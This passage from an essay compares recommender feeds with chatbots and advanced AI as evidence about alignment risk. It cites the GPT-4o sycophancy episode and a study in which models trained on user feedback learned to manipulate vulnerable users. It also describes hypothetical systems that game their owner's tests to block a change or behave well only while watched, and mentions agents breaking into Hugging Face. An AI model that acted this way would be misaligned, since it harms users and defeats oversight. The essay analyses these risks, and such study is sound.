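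Suppose a company plans to halve the weight on predicted replies in its feed's ranking formula next Monday. The feed will use the old formula until then and the new one afterwards. A planning system whose goal was to get replies, and which knew about the change, would foresee getting fewer of them from Monday onwards. It would have a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by making the old weight look good in the company's tests. Both systems have the same flawed objective, but only the planner would work against its owner. Feeds are therefore some evidence that flawed objectives cause harm at scale, but almost no evidence that such objectives lead systems to work against their owners.

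In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon defend a more practical kind of continuity, based on shared engineering problems. They point out that both feeds and advanced AI need to learn from small amounts of careful human feedback, understand goals stated in ordinary language, and withstand manipulation. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack the big platforms, so a widely used aligned recommender would be a tougher test of robustness than any laboratory could stage. Vendrov also proposed trying iterated amplification on recommenders. In this scheme for supervising advanced AI, a person judges a system's work with help from copies of the system.

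The two guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). But they could also imagine 0.1% or 90%, a range too wide to be of much use. Their case for using feeds as a testing ground has also weakened since 2019, because hundreds of millions of people now talk to language models, which are much closer to the systems alignment researchers worry about.

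### Planning, or repeating what worked

Shah says the core feature of the alignment problem is that a system acts deliberately and makes plans in unfamiliar situations, and he thinks recommenders don't do this. He therefore expects little of the work on recommenders to carry over to alignment, and he would rather people who care about alignment worked on it directly.

Vendrov called this the real crux. He replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective, and that they constantly meet new situations because the world keeps changing. A commenter under *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* asked how he knew, and thought most systems trained this way are better described as repeating what worked well in the past, with possible exceptions among the largest, such as the game-playing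 program AlphaZero.

The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained showed partisan readers the other side's articles first and their own side's later. It may have planned this or repeated what had worked. The sequence is complex, but the system found it by trial and error on readers who all reacted in the same way. One could test which it was by changing how the readers react and telling the system about the change without retraining it. The system would drop the strategy if it were planning and continue it if it were repeating what had worked.

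In an experiment that Shah describes in the Future of Life Institute interview, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, jumping over obstacles and enemies to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged everything skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and stayed there. Shah thinks experts could have predicted this result, so he doesn't regard it as good evidence that systems will pick up arbitrary goals. But the failure was purely technical, because nobody had an incentive to build an agent that ignores the coin. Audits and experiments on feeds have found nothing comparable, though few of them looked for it.

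Another version of the argument from difference concerns incentives. If the problem with feeds comes from what companies want, as O'Reilly's essays suggest, then we can learn little from feeds about whether engineers could align a system whose owner sincerely wanted it aligned. Facebook's engineers, for example, needed only to set the weight on angry reactions to zero.

I think this version underrates how hard the task would be for a well-meaning company. Platforms already struggle to predict users' survey answers. A commenter under Vendrov and Nixon's essay imagined a company that collects as many considered judgements as it can afford and trains a model on them. The model might then give high scores to dreadful posts, such as ones encouraging suicide, because it had seen nothing like them in training. So incentives can hide a technical problem that would appear as soon as the company tried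 to do better. Learning from limited feedback what people value is part of alignment, but people could solve that problem and still not know how to handle a system that deceives its makers.

OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI plainly didn't want the break-in, whereas one can always suspect that the owner of a recommendation feed is content with the feed's results.

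### Chatbots that learn to please

Chatbots are a useful intermediate case between feeds and the more capable AI that people fear. They are far more capable than ranking models, but companies also train them partly on users' reactions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The weights on those signals matter in much the same way as the weights in a ranking formula. For an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

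Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but its launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' concerns and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April.

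The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its early explanation was that several changes, each helpful-looking alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

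This looks like a misspecified objective that the company corrected, judging by the earlier questions about an operator's intent. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew a version that had done well in its tests. However, this account comes from the company itself, and users were already mocking the model in public, so keeping it would have hurt the company.

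The episode supports the argument from continuity because a different technology failed in the same way as clickbait ranking. Engineers used a signal that was easy to collect, the result did well in a short test, and the harm became obvious only in wide use. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the episode also supports Shah's view. The model did nothing to prevent its own replacement, and people made the decisive mistake when they overruled their testers.

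*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested what happens if training on approval goes further. It used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that imitate ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

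A calculation with invented numbers shows why a more capable model might do this when a weaker one wouldn't. Suppose ordinary and vulnerable users both approve of honest answers 60% of the time. Ordinary users approve of flattery 55% of the time, but vulnerable users, who are 2% of the total, approve of it 90% of the time.

| Approval from | Honest with everyone | Flatters everyone | Flatters only vulnerable users |
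|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Vulnerable users | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| All users | 60% | 55.7% | 60.6% |

A model that can't tell its users apart does best by being honest with everyone, but once it can, it does best by flattering the vulnerable. The objective is the same, so the harm here comes entirely from the extra capability. It would also be easy to miss, because the company would see approval rise by 0.6 points and might well launch the new version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and 2% of that is 10 million.

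Williams and Carroll's experiment is the best support for continuity among the chatbot cases, because the models deceived users without anyone asking them to. Like the simulations of recommenders, it shows that training can produce manipulation, but not how often real chatbots manipulate people, because the experiment used simulated users whose approval a model could win that way. Another limit is that the models deceived the users who rated them, whereas the system in Shah's story deceives its developers so that it can escape their control.

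### A Google paper on repeating the mistake

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper by researchers at Google, explicitly compares generative AI to feeds. It defines alignment myopia as focusing on what people prefer in the moment, with too little attention to what follows. Developers mostly train chatbots on ratings of single responses, but a habit of relying on a chatbot can do harm even if every response deserves a good rating. For example, a student who asks a chatbot to solve each homework problem may be right to rate every answer highly, and then find that she can't solve the problems in the exam.

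The paper reviews other people's findings on thinking skills, relationships, emotions and identity, and reports no experiment of its own. The findings are mixed. AI companions can relieve loneliness, and rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make somebody more confident in the real one. But sycophantic chatbots can make people less willing to make up after a quarrel. A year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI found that they became more productive at first, while their expertise gradually eroded.

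The paper's lesson from recommenders is that replacing clicks with a longer-term measure isn't enough if that measure is only whether people come back. The Google researchers fear that chatbot developers will also settle for retention, with more at stake because people use chatbots for work, learning and emotional support. That warning is plausible, but it doesn't show that feeds foreshadow a loss of control over AI, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

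The remedy it proposes, training on signals gathered over months or years, is also risky because a system rewarded for long-run results can gain by changing its users, as far-sighted recommenders can. If the reward were based on users' satisfaction with their lives a year later, a capable chatbot could raise it by helping them or by lowering their expectations. It might be safer to use long-run results in deciding which versions to launch, but not in the training reward. Repeated launch decisions can also select for systems that influence their users, but much more slowly.

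### What to do if the analogy holds

If feeds and chatbots go wrong for the same reason, companies should measure long-run effects before they rely on short tests. They could keep a random group of users on an older version for several months and compare the two groups' skills, relationships and well-being as well as their use of the product. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* explains that this is hard because diary studies and panels are difficult to run on a large scale, many other things affect people's lives over a year, and the results usually arrive after developers have finished the model.

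Companies should also let a qualitative warning stop a launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to do this even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to add a trial phase for volunteers. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps such promises, which is one reason for independent audits.

Auditors should deliberately recruit or simulate vulnerable users, because small random panels may miss them. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random panel of 20 people has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. A panel would need about 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors should also see the reward signals and the records of launch decisions. The transcripts of GPT-4o's conversations would have shown the flattery, but not that the company's own testers had noticed something wrong.

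Fixing feeds would not necessarily make advanced AI safe. A feed ranks posts the same way whether or not anyone is auditing it, so patient measurement will eventually reveal what it does. The system in Shah's story behaves well because people are watching, so it could pass the same audit. Alignment research may also do more to improve feeds than work on feeds does to improve alignment. Stray and colleagues found that platforms had dealt with their problems one at a time, seldom involving users, and they looked to alignment research for more direct ways to learn people's values.

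Success with feeds could also do harm. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon warn that a method for turning down anger can also turn it up, and that a company able to serve people's long-term goals could use the same ability to make its product more addictive. They also worry that people who came to see their feeds as transparent and kind might trust AI in general too much and hand it more decisions. If the methods that worked on feeds then failed on more capable systems, people would have less control over those systems and be less able to correct them.
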